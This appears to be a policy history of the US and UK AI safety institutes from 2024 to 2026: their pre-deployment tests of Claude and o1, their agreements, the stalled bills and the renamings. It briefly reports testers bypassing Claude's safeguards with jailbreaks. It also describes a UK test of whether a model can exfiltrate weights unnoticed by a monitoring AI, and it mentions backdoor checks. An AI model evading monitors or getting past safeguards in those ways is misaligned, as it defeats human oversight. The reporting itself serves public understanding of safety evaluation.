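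The day after the institute was announced, NIST invited any organisation with relevant expertise to join a consortium. Members would sign a cooperative research agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outsiders, and contribute specialists, data, models, computing infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. When the consortium started work in February 2024, it had more than 200 members, including large companies, start-ups, universities, civil society groups and state and local governments. The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* called it the largest collection of testing teams yet assembled.

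The consortium suited the slow, open work of agreeing on methods, and it gave hundreds of organisations some stake in the institute. But no company would show an unreleased model to a group that included its competitors, so the institute needed private agreements with individual developers to get access to those models.

Raimondo published the institute's strategy in May, as the Seoul summit began. It aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the other organisations working on the problem. The Department of Commerce also announced plans for an international network of safety institutes, and said the American one had recently established a presence in the San Francisco area, close to the leading developers.

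The institute justified all this in largely commercial terms, arguing that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation". Lekas, vice-president of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called the institute a cornerstone for the science of AI safety and for responsible innovation. The commercial argument was a good way to win over people who doubted that AI was dangerous. But it also made safety a means to faster adoption, so a government that thought safety work was slowing adoption could use the same reasoning against that work.

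### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

At first the US institute learned about unreleased models second-hand. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the UK institute tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's account and complains that the UK institute seemed to have had only shallow access. That complaint is based on what Anthropic left out, so it is at most a reasonable suspicion.

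On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. The memoranda set a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, and also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

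The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST's announcement does not specify which models count as major or how long before a launch the testers would get them, and it mentions no power to delay a release. The companies could reject the institute's suggestions and launch on schedule. Google, Meta and xAI were not part of the announcement.

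Still, this was more specific than the Bletchley statement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted a growing push at the time to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California. That fits the idea that companies cooperate more readily when they expect a law, though OpenAI and Anthropic may well have wanted the tests anyway, for free expertise or good publicity.

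### The joint tests of late 2024

The agreements soon led to joint testing. The American and British institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and then o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings. They gave the companies their initial findings before the models were released.

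Both exercises covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. When testing Claude, the institutes also tried to break its safeguards. Many of the tests were agent tasks, in which the model had a command line, a programming tool and a limited number of steps. In the hacking challenges, the model got ten attempts at each task, and the testers counted it as solved if any attempt worked, because a real attacker can also keep trying.

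The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figure in brackets is the score of the best comparison model, which for o1 could be the upgraded Claude. The scores are from late 2024 and don't show what AI can do now.

| Test | Run by | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
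| 40 public hacking challenges | US institute | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK institute | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine learning models | US institute | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK institute | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK institute | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. The full Claude report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so one challenge separates 36% from 29%. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists 13 and gives the same version of Claude 46%. One more success and one fewer challenge would account for the whole rise from 36%. The o1 report also gives conflicting figures for o1's own score at this level, 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed results.

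The clearest advance was on the public hacking challenges from past competitions. In these, o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them solved. However, no model in the test solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

The US institute tested the models' biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on questions about laboratory protocols, cloning and scientific figures. When given software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences. Similar tools also raised o1's scores. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology findings on either model.

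The clearest finding was that Claude's safeguards could be bypassed. The US institute bypassed them in most cases using publicly available attacks, and the UK institute did so routinely using both public and private methods. Both noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other models, and that a company may have further protections outside the model.

In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The testers had limited time and wrote that ordinary users would probably find ways to get more out of the models. OpenAI also gave them an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version. The testers adjusted their setup to help the model recover from errors, but the British team said it could not assess the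 upper limit of o1's abilities.

Readers also had to wait for the institutes' results, which were published four weeks after the release for Claude and 13 days after for o1. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing, and OpenAI wrote in its safety report on o1 that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report". Someone deciding whether to use o1 in its first week could learn that two governments had tested it, but not what they had found.

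The exercise did succeed in building readiness, though. The two governments agreed on a way of working, obtained models from two competing companies, and produced results to compare with later ones. For o1, the US institute also brought in a group of specialists that a private testing company would find hard to assemble: cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and biology specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

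### Two bills and no law

In April 2024, while it was negotiating with companies, Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican Senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill to make the institute permanent (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*). The bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, was also meant to set up testing facilities with the national laboratories, prize competitions, and public datasets for AI research.

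In late July, more than 45 technology organisations, companies and safety groups wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee in support of the bill. They warned that without such an institute the country "risks ceding leadership to other countries" in developing AI measurements and standards (Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*). The committee approved the bill two days later. Young praised the bill's voluntary standards, and Blackburn stressed that it would identify regulations holding AI back (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*).

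Republicans Jay Obernolte and Frank Lucas and Democrats Ted Lieu and Zoe Lofgren introduced a smaller bill in the House, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, on 9 September, as U.S. Congress' *H.R. 9497* (2024) shows. The House science committee approved it two days later. House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's supporters, along with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted much stricter rules for those companies.

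The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares the two bills clause by clause in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024).

| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Appointments allowed | 30, until 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Money specified | None | $10 million for 2025 |
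| Expiry | Testing programme after 7 years | Whole section after 6 years |
| Power to enforce | None | None |

The House bill dropped "safety" from the centre's name several months before the change of government, but kept the word in the centre's mission, along with reliability, robustness and security. Under the bill, no federal or state authority could use information from a company to regulate that company, so its sponsors evidently thought cooperation depended on that assurance.

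The Future of Life Institute thought both bills were too weak. It considered $10 million insufficient and even 30 appointments "extremely restrictive". It also expected reliance on voluntary cooperation to limit what the new body could achieve.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, had the opposite worry. He saw the Biden administration's AI policy as the beginning of heavy-handed regulation, and wanted the federal government to leave AI largely alone, as it had the early internet. The bills gave him little to object to directly, since both ruled out enforcement. But his concern that voluntary guidance might lead to compulsory rules had some basis in the 2023 order, which based a compulsory report on NIST's red-teaming guidance. The House bill partly addressed this concern by limiting the use of companies' information, though no bill could have stopped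 Congress from passing stricter laws later.

Neither chamber voted on its bill. The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* shows no action on the House bill after the committee's voice vote in September. The Senate bill did not reach the calendar of business ready for the full Senate until 18 December, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. By then the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had become a sponsor, but just over two weeks remained before the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, when unpassed bills lapse. A minor bill that late usually needs the consent of every senator, and the two chambers would also have had to agree on a single text.

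After the November elections, opponents had no reason to compromise, because Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate and Cruz was about to become the committee's chairman. The institute's supporters had sponsors from both parties and the backing of the largest AI companies, but no deadline forced anyone to act. In 2026, senators revived their bill (Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026)) and Obernolte introduced a new one in the House (U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)).

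### Ten million dollars and no statute

Congress had created NIST, but a president and a commerce secretary had set up the institute inside it on their own authority. Their successors could rename the institute, give it different work or close it without asking Congress. They could also replace its director or let its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic lapse.

The US institute was also small. Its successor receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A body of that size depends heavily on a few specialists, who could earn far more at the companies they test. A new government could end its usefulness without abolishing it, by making those specialists want to leave.

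The failed bills would have solved only part of this. The House bill guaranteed no money beyond the first year, and neither bill obliged companies to share their models. But a law would have turned the institute's tasks into duties that only Congress could remove. The House bill also required an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and progress, which would have shown legislators if the work was shrinking. Without a law, the institute's future after 20 January 2025 depended on whether the new administration found it useful.

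## Britain replaces "safety" with "security", February 2025

Labour had promised binding rules for powerful AI while in opposition, but by January 2025 its government was talking mostly about growth. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at the request of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. In it, he urged ministers to "be on the side of innovators" and to build data centres, train specialists and put AI into public services. He also wanted the UK institute to keep growing, and wanted any new regulation to protect the trust the institute had built with AI companies. In its response, the government agreed and said it intended to make the institute a statutory body.

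On 11 February the US vice-president, JD Vance, spoke at a summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said (Shivaram, 2025). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". More than 60 countries signed a declaration in favour of open, ethical and safe AI, but the United States did not (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). Britain did not sign either. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

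### What Kyle announced

Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. Axios (2025) had reported the plan the day before. Kyle did not need Parliament's consent, because the institute's remit came from a 2023 policy paper, not a statute. He also set out the change in a press release and, ten days later, in a written statement and a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee.

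The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI. One early subject was the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

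In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI can advance. He then also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. He said the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies.

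Freedom of speech and bias were now outside the institute's remit. Kyle said its scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) explained that his department dealt with those matters elsewhere, through work such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. Neither is an obvious substitute, because the institute could examine a frontier model before release, and Kyle named nobody else who would check such a model for bias at that stage.

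It was odd to exclude freedom of speech, because the founding paper had not listed it among the institute's testing priorities. The closest priorities were disinformation and manipulation, and Kyle didn't mention either as a subject for the institute.

He also insisted in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In his written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who remained chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. The institute's powers did not change. Kyle said in Munich that its testing was "not a barrier to market access".

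### The old and new remits compared

The difference was partly in what the government meant by "security". The 2023 definition covered only attacks on AI systems, whereas Kyle used the word for threats to the nation and for crime. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon therefore went from safety work to security work, although the testers do the same thing.

The ministerial documents are short, so the institute's own plans are a useful check on them. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) summarised in May, lists six areas of risk. The table compares them with the 2023 priorities and Kyle's statements.

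| Subject in the 2023 founding paper | Kyle's statements, February 2025 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Kept, and named first | "Cyber misuse" and "dual-use science" |
| Crime (2023 paper: cybercrime) | Widened to fraud and child sexual abuse | "Criminal misuse" |
| Strength of safeguards | Kept | A safeguards team, outside the six areas |
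| Loss of control | In the speech, letter and written statement, but not the press release | "Autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Not mentioned | "Human influence" |
| Effects on democracy and institutions | Only as a target for hostile users of AI | Closest match is "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Excluded | Not one of the six areas |
| Privacy | Not mentioned | Not one of the six areas |

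The agenda keeps most of the 2023 list but drops bias. It includes manipulation as a separate area, although Kyle had left it out, so the institute evidently had some room to interpret what ministers said. The institute describes the agenda as a snapshot of current priorities, and like the founding paper, it does not bind ministers.

### Where loss of control stood

Several early readers thought the institute had stopped working on loss of control. Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), published in Fortune, said it no longer appeared to be looking at the "potential for AI running amok". *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, explained why the new word suggested this. Safety covers faults in the thing itself, as in aviation, whereas security usually implies an attacker. The Center noted that the harms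 on the British list all had a clear perpetrator. It compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe.

This was wrong about the policy, though it was a fair reading of the press release, which is entirely about people misusing AI. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The letter to Onwurah is milder but repeats a warning from Yoshua Bengio's international report that risks may come "from the models themselves". Kyle argued that Britain would soon rely on AI in its economy and critical infrastructure, so a model that acted on its own could threaten the country's security just as a hostile user could.

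According to the research agenda, the autonomous systems team asks whether a model could get around the controls that people place on it, and whether it would be inclined to try. The team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster and work backwards to the combination of failures that would cause it. It then breaks a dangerous ability down into smaller ones and builds a test for each. In one test, the testers give a model a legitimate job and check whether it can also copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without a second AI noticing.

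Loss of control became less prominent in the official documents. It was one of four headings in the founding paper, but in February 2025 it was a passage near the end of a speech and a paragraph near the end of a letter. The agenda's short definition of the area begins with "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control", which again attributes the danger to human misuse. But the AI Security Institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas on its website in 2026, and it continued to publish results on them.

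### A deal with Anthropic and a link to defence

The government announced the institute's new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the agreement the day before. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out plans for the company and Kyle's department to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also hoped to work together on scientific research, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves future purchasing decisions open.

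One clause, on testing, provides for Anthropic and the institute to continue their research on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. Anthropic also promised in its own announcement to keep working closely with the institute.

The partnership with Anthropic raises a concern about the institute's independence. The UK government had said in 2023 that it wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Now the department that housed the institute was also promoting a partnership with a company whose models the institute tested, and it hoped to sign similar deals with others. According to Anthropic, the department later chose it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for job seekers. After that, a bad test result for Anthropic's model, Claude, would be awkward for the department as well as for the company.

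No public evidence shows that the deal led the institute to weaken a test. A separate Sovereign AI unit in the department arranged the deal, and the memorandum gives Anthropic no say over evaluations. The institute already depended on companies' goodwill, so the conflict of interest was not new. But outsiders see only some of the institute's results, so they would have trouble noticing if it had tested a partner less strictly.

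The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, raised a related objection to the link with the defence laboratory. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She argued that these models have security weaknesses that are hard to patch, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear such systems for use too early. She wrote that proper evaluation had to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

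The government described the link differently. According to Kyle's letter, the two bodies would assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning scientific skills that could serve both peaceful research and weapons development. Such assessments cover what an enemy or a terrorist might do with a model. None of the February documents gives the institute the job of approving models for the armed forces, so Khlaaf was objecting to a step ministers had not announced.

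Her concern was still plausible. When Anthropic announced the British deal, it mentioned, as an example of government use, a partnership to make Claude available in classified American systems. If a British ministry bought a similar product, it could cite the institute's tests to support the purchase.

### An accurate label

The government said the old name had been misleading and the new one described the work better. There is good evidence for this. The institute had narrowed its misuse work a year earlier, and the joint tests with the Americans in late 2024 included nothing on bias. Bhatti, a critic, also gave some support in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted the institute to promote AI adoption instead. She thought the rebranding achieved little because the focus "has always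 been primarily on extreme risks".

The word "primarily" leaves out the institute's work on bias, which was a small part of what it did. When Rishi Sunak set up the institute, he said it would explore "all the risks", including "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Its first demonstrations included the test of career advice to richer and poorer teenagers. Meyer noted that the institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects.

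### A concession to Washington

The timing made many people suspect that Britain was trying to please the Trump administration. Meyer described a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with it. Britain and the US had both just declined to sign the Paris declaration, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to see what in the text the British government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed Britain's refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

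Ministers had also delayed a bill that would have required companies to submit models to the institute, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cites anonymous Labour sources who told The Guardian that the delay was meant to please the Trump administration.

In Paris, Vance promised American AI "free from ideological bias" and said his government would never restrict free speech. Three days later Kyle excluded the same two subjects. His mention of free speech is hard to explain unless he had an American audience in mind, or at least critics at home who shared its concerns.

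Downing Street denied any such motive over the Paris declaration, telling the BBC, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, also concluded that the two governments had refused to sign for very different reasons. Kyle's actions also suggest that he wasn't copying Vance. He devoted part of his speech to the catastrophe of losing control of AI, and he renamed the British institute almost four months before the Americans renamed theirs.

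No published document shows that Washington asked for the change. The most likely explanation is that ministers wanted the institute to remain useful to a US administration that disliked the word "safety", and found they could drop the word while keeping most of the work. They had a practical reason to want good relations, since most of the companies the institute needed access to were American. The two governments later signed a technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which commits the UK institute and the US centre to work together on measuring models' abilities and to exchange staff. The name change may have helped secure those commitments, or the two teams may simply have wanted to go on working together.

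Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was relaxed about the name for similar reasons. He said that the title could change "but the work needs to go on", according to MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

### A real narrowing

Others thought the institute's work had shrunk. Birtwistle told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. UKAuthority, a public-sector news site, quoted his view that the government was pivoting from "safety" towards "national security". Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

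Some accounts exaggerated the change. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats, which leaves out most of what the table above lists.

Nine months later, *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) made the most detailed case that Britain had turned sharply away from AI safety to align itself with the United States. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, found that the institute had removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" from its public material, and had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", a term she called obscure. She also reported that Britain and America had proposed a new name for the international network of safety institutes, and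 that the other members had refused.

Her evidence on wording is uneven. Clifford had already recommended research on "societal resilience", under that name, in January, before the institute was renamed, so the term did not come from the renaming. The deleted phrases "unequal outcomes" and "individual welfare" are stronger evidence, because they refer to harms to particular people, which a programme on society's overall resilience to AI may never measure.

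Rachovitsa also wrote that the institute now focused only on security risks, and she defined AI security as the protection of AI systems and infrastructure from outside threats. That is close to the government's 2023 definition, which Kyle had abandoned. A remit that narrow would exclude not only bias but also biological weapons, which are part of the institute's research agenda. She acknowledged that Britain, unlike America, had continued to help lead the network's joint tests, but doubted whether it would do so on topics other than security.

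The institute's focus therefore narrowed, but less than she suggested, and the change mainly affected people whom biased systems treat unfairly. Unlike most other problems on the institute's list, bias seldom looks like an emergency. A government preparing for a sudden crisis can easily leave it out, as a minister did without a vote in February 2025.

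## The United States replaces "safety" with "standards and innovation", 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. This removed the instruction behind the compulsory reporting rule for AI developers, but it did not close the US institute, which the Commerce Department had announced separately.

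A second order, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), put the institute at more risk. Trump signed it on 23 January. It required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". The order did not mention the institute, but its wording was broad enough to cover most of NIST's recent work on AI. The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

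Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left on 5 February, as Dastin reported for Reuters. NIST's director had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither the agency nor the institute had a permanent head. Vice-President Vance went to the Paris summit the following week, but the institute's staff were not invited.

### The firings at NIST

On 19 February Axios (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that this would gut the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to roughly 500 and reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not decided how many would go.

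The cuts were part of a government-wide drive by DOGE, the "efficiency" team led by the businessman Elon Musk. DOGE was targeting employees still on probation, which typically lasts a year. That included most of the institute's staff, because the institute was so new. Axios noted that nobody yet knew whether the administration objected to their work or had picked the people who were easiest to fire.

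Critics responded quickly. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, quoted Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under Biden, told Axios that even if Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted a different policy, they would do best to keep and expand the technical staff.

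On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, far fewer than people had feared. According to Axios, 42 of them worked in the offices that run the government's semiconductor programme, and none were technical staff. The institute had also kept testing models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that winter, it said the American and British institutes had both examined the model beforehand.

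### New wording for research partners

That spring NIST reworded the research agreement that members of the institute's consortium sign. According to Smith (2025), drawing on a report in Wired, NIST now told partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to offer. In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs.

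Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, also reported that the president's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The language comes from the January order, which calls for AI "free from ideological bias" and lists human flourishing and economic competitiveness among its goals.

Peter Kyle had told the UK institute not to work on bias. The Americans kept the word but used it to mean political slant rather than unfair treatment of groups of people. It is harder to tell how much this changed anyone's research, because an agreement lists priorities, not the experiments that were done. When NIST relaunched the consortium under a new name in May 2026, one of its six task groups was to work on the "bias and limitations of generative tools", according to FedScoop.

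### Lutnick's statement, function by function

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would stay inside NIST and serve as the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six functions. The table compares them with the institute's 2024 strategy and work, and splits the second function, which covers both agreements and evaluations.

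| Function in June 2025 | Nearest equivalent in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems | Guidance and good practice on AI safety | Reworded |
| Voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Kept |
| Unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Tests on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development | Kept, but reworded |
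| Assessments of American and adversary AI, foreign adoption and international competition | None | New |
| Checks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None | New |
| Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Government specialists joined the tests of OpenAI's o1 | Kept |
| Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and American dominance of international standards | A cooperative network of safety institutes | International role kept, purpose new |

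The voluntary agreements changed least, and a company could still refuse to share a model.

The centre's evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples omit one subject of the 2024 tests, whether a model could improve other AI models, though "such as" left room for it. That subject matters to people who expect AI to speed up its own development. The word "demonstrable" is more awkward for a body that is supposed to prepare for trouble. Read strictly, it would limit the centre to dangers that somebody has already shown to exist, but testers often can't say whether a risk is demonstrable until they have looked.

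The centre's two new functions concerning foreign systems depended less on American companies' goodwill, because anyone can download and examine a Chinese model whose developer has published its weights. The tests were familiar, since a question about making a pathogen is the same whichever country the model comes from. But assessing "the state of international AI competition" is closer to intelligence analysis than to measurement.

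The last function, resisting foreign regulation, fits NIST least well. Other countries use American measurements partly because they trust the agency to be neutral, and Lutnick now wanted its AI centre to argue against their laws. One critic of the change wrote in Tech Policy Press that the centre seemed interested "not in collaboration, but in capture", but conceded that the old institute had also been a place for America to assert its dominance. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing the following January, includes dominance of international standards in its summary of Lutnick's functions but leaves out resistance to foreign regulation.

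The statement uses "safety" only in the institute's old name. It also does not mention marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. Kelly had described that as a focus of the institute in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

### Standards that limit nobody

Lutnick complained in the statement of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence he said the centre would evaluate and enhance American AI innovation and ensure that commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece published the next day.

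On the most charitable reading, Lutnick meant two different sets of standards, bad ones that the Biden administration had used as a cover for control and good ones that protect the country. But the institute never had the power to limit anyone. If Lutnick had a real rule in mind, it was most likely the draft reporting rule, which had lapsed with Biden's order.

His promise to "ensure" security is the bigger problem. If the centre finds that a new model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, it can tell the company and other agencies and suggest a fix, but it cannot stop the launch. If the company launches anyway, the centre has not ensured security. If another authority blocks the launch, a standard has still limited an innovator.

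Lutnick had described a more workable idea at his confirmation hearing in January. He praised NIST's voluntary approach to cybersecurity and wanted a similar "light-touch model" for AI, with American standards that the rest of the world would follow. Even without a regulator, such standards can limit companies when customers, insurers or government buyers insist on them. This market pressure works reasonably well when a bad product harms its buyer, but less well when a model helps a stranger make a weapon, because the victims aren't the customers.

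The phrase "evaluate and enhance" also gives the centre two jobs that can conflict. A tester that must help American AI succeed has a reason to go easy on it. The British ministry had a similar reason once it signed a partnership with Anthropic. The two jobs will often be compatible, because a company may well want to hear about a serious flaw before its customers find it. Conflict is more likely over flaws that are expensive to fix and that few customers would notice.

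### The centre's tasks in the AI Action Plan

The White House's action plan, published on 23 July 2025, contains far more detail about the centre than Lutnick's statement does. The centre appears in more than a dozen recommendations in the text archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It leads only a few of them and assists other agencies with the rest.

The central task was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan justified testing American models on the grounds that America was ahead of its adversaries, so the risks in its own models were "likely to be a preview" of what those adversaries would soon have. This focus on foreign competition gave an administration suspicious of AI safety its own reason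 to continue the institute's main work.

The centre was also to lead the search for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, especially where American infrastructure relied on them. It was to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

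Many of the other tasks concerned emergencies and defence. The centre would help to:

- set technical standards for high-security data centres;
- protect AI companies from hackers and disloyal insiders;
- share warnings about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure;
- write AI into the plans and toolkits of teams that respond to cyber incidents.

Under the plan, agencies' security officers were to consult the centre when an incident involved AI. This provision comes closest to a readiness mandate, since it would establish in advance whom to call.

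The plan brought back loss of control, which Lutnick had not mentioned, as a research topic. It proposed that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, work with the centre and the National Science Foundation on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The House committee's briefing explains AI control as keeping AI systems under human control. The plan's stated reason for the research was military. Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to rely on one where lives are at stake. The programme could therefore appeal both to researchers worried about runaway AI and to generals worried about unreliable weapons.

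Although the plan opens with a call to remove "onerous regulation", it recommends that the centre help write guidelines for federal agencies that want to evaluate AI themselves, including for compliance with existing law. It adds that regulators should, over time, explore using such evaluations when they apply those laws to AI. This gave the centre no powers, but agencies that do have powers could use its methods.

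### Tasks without matching money or law

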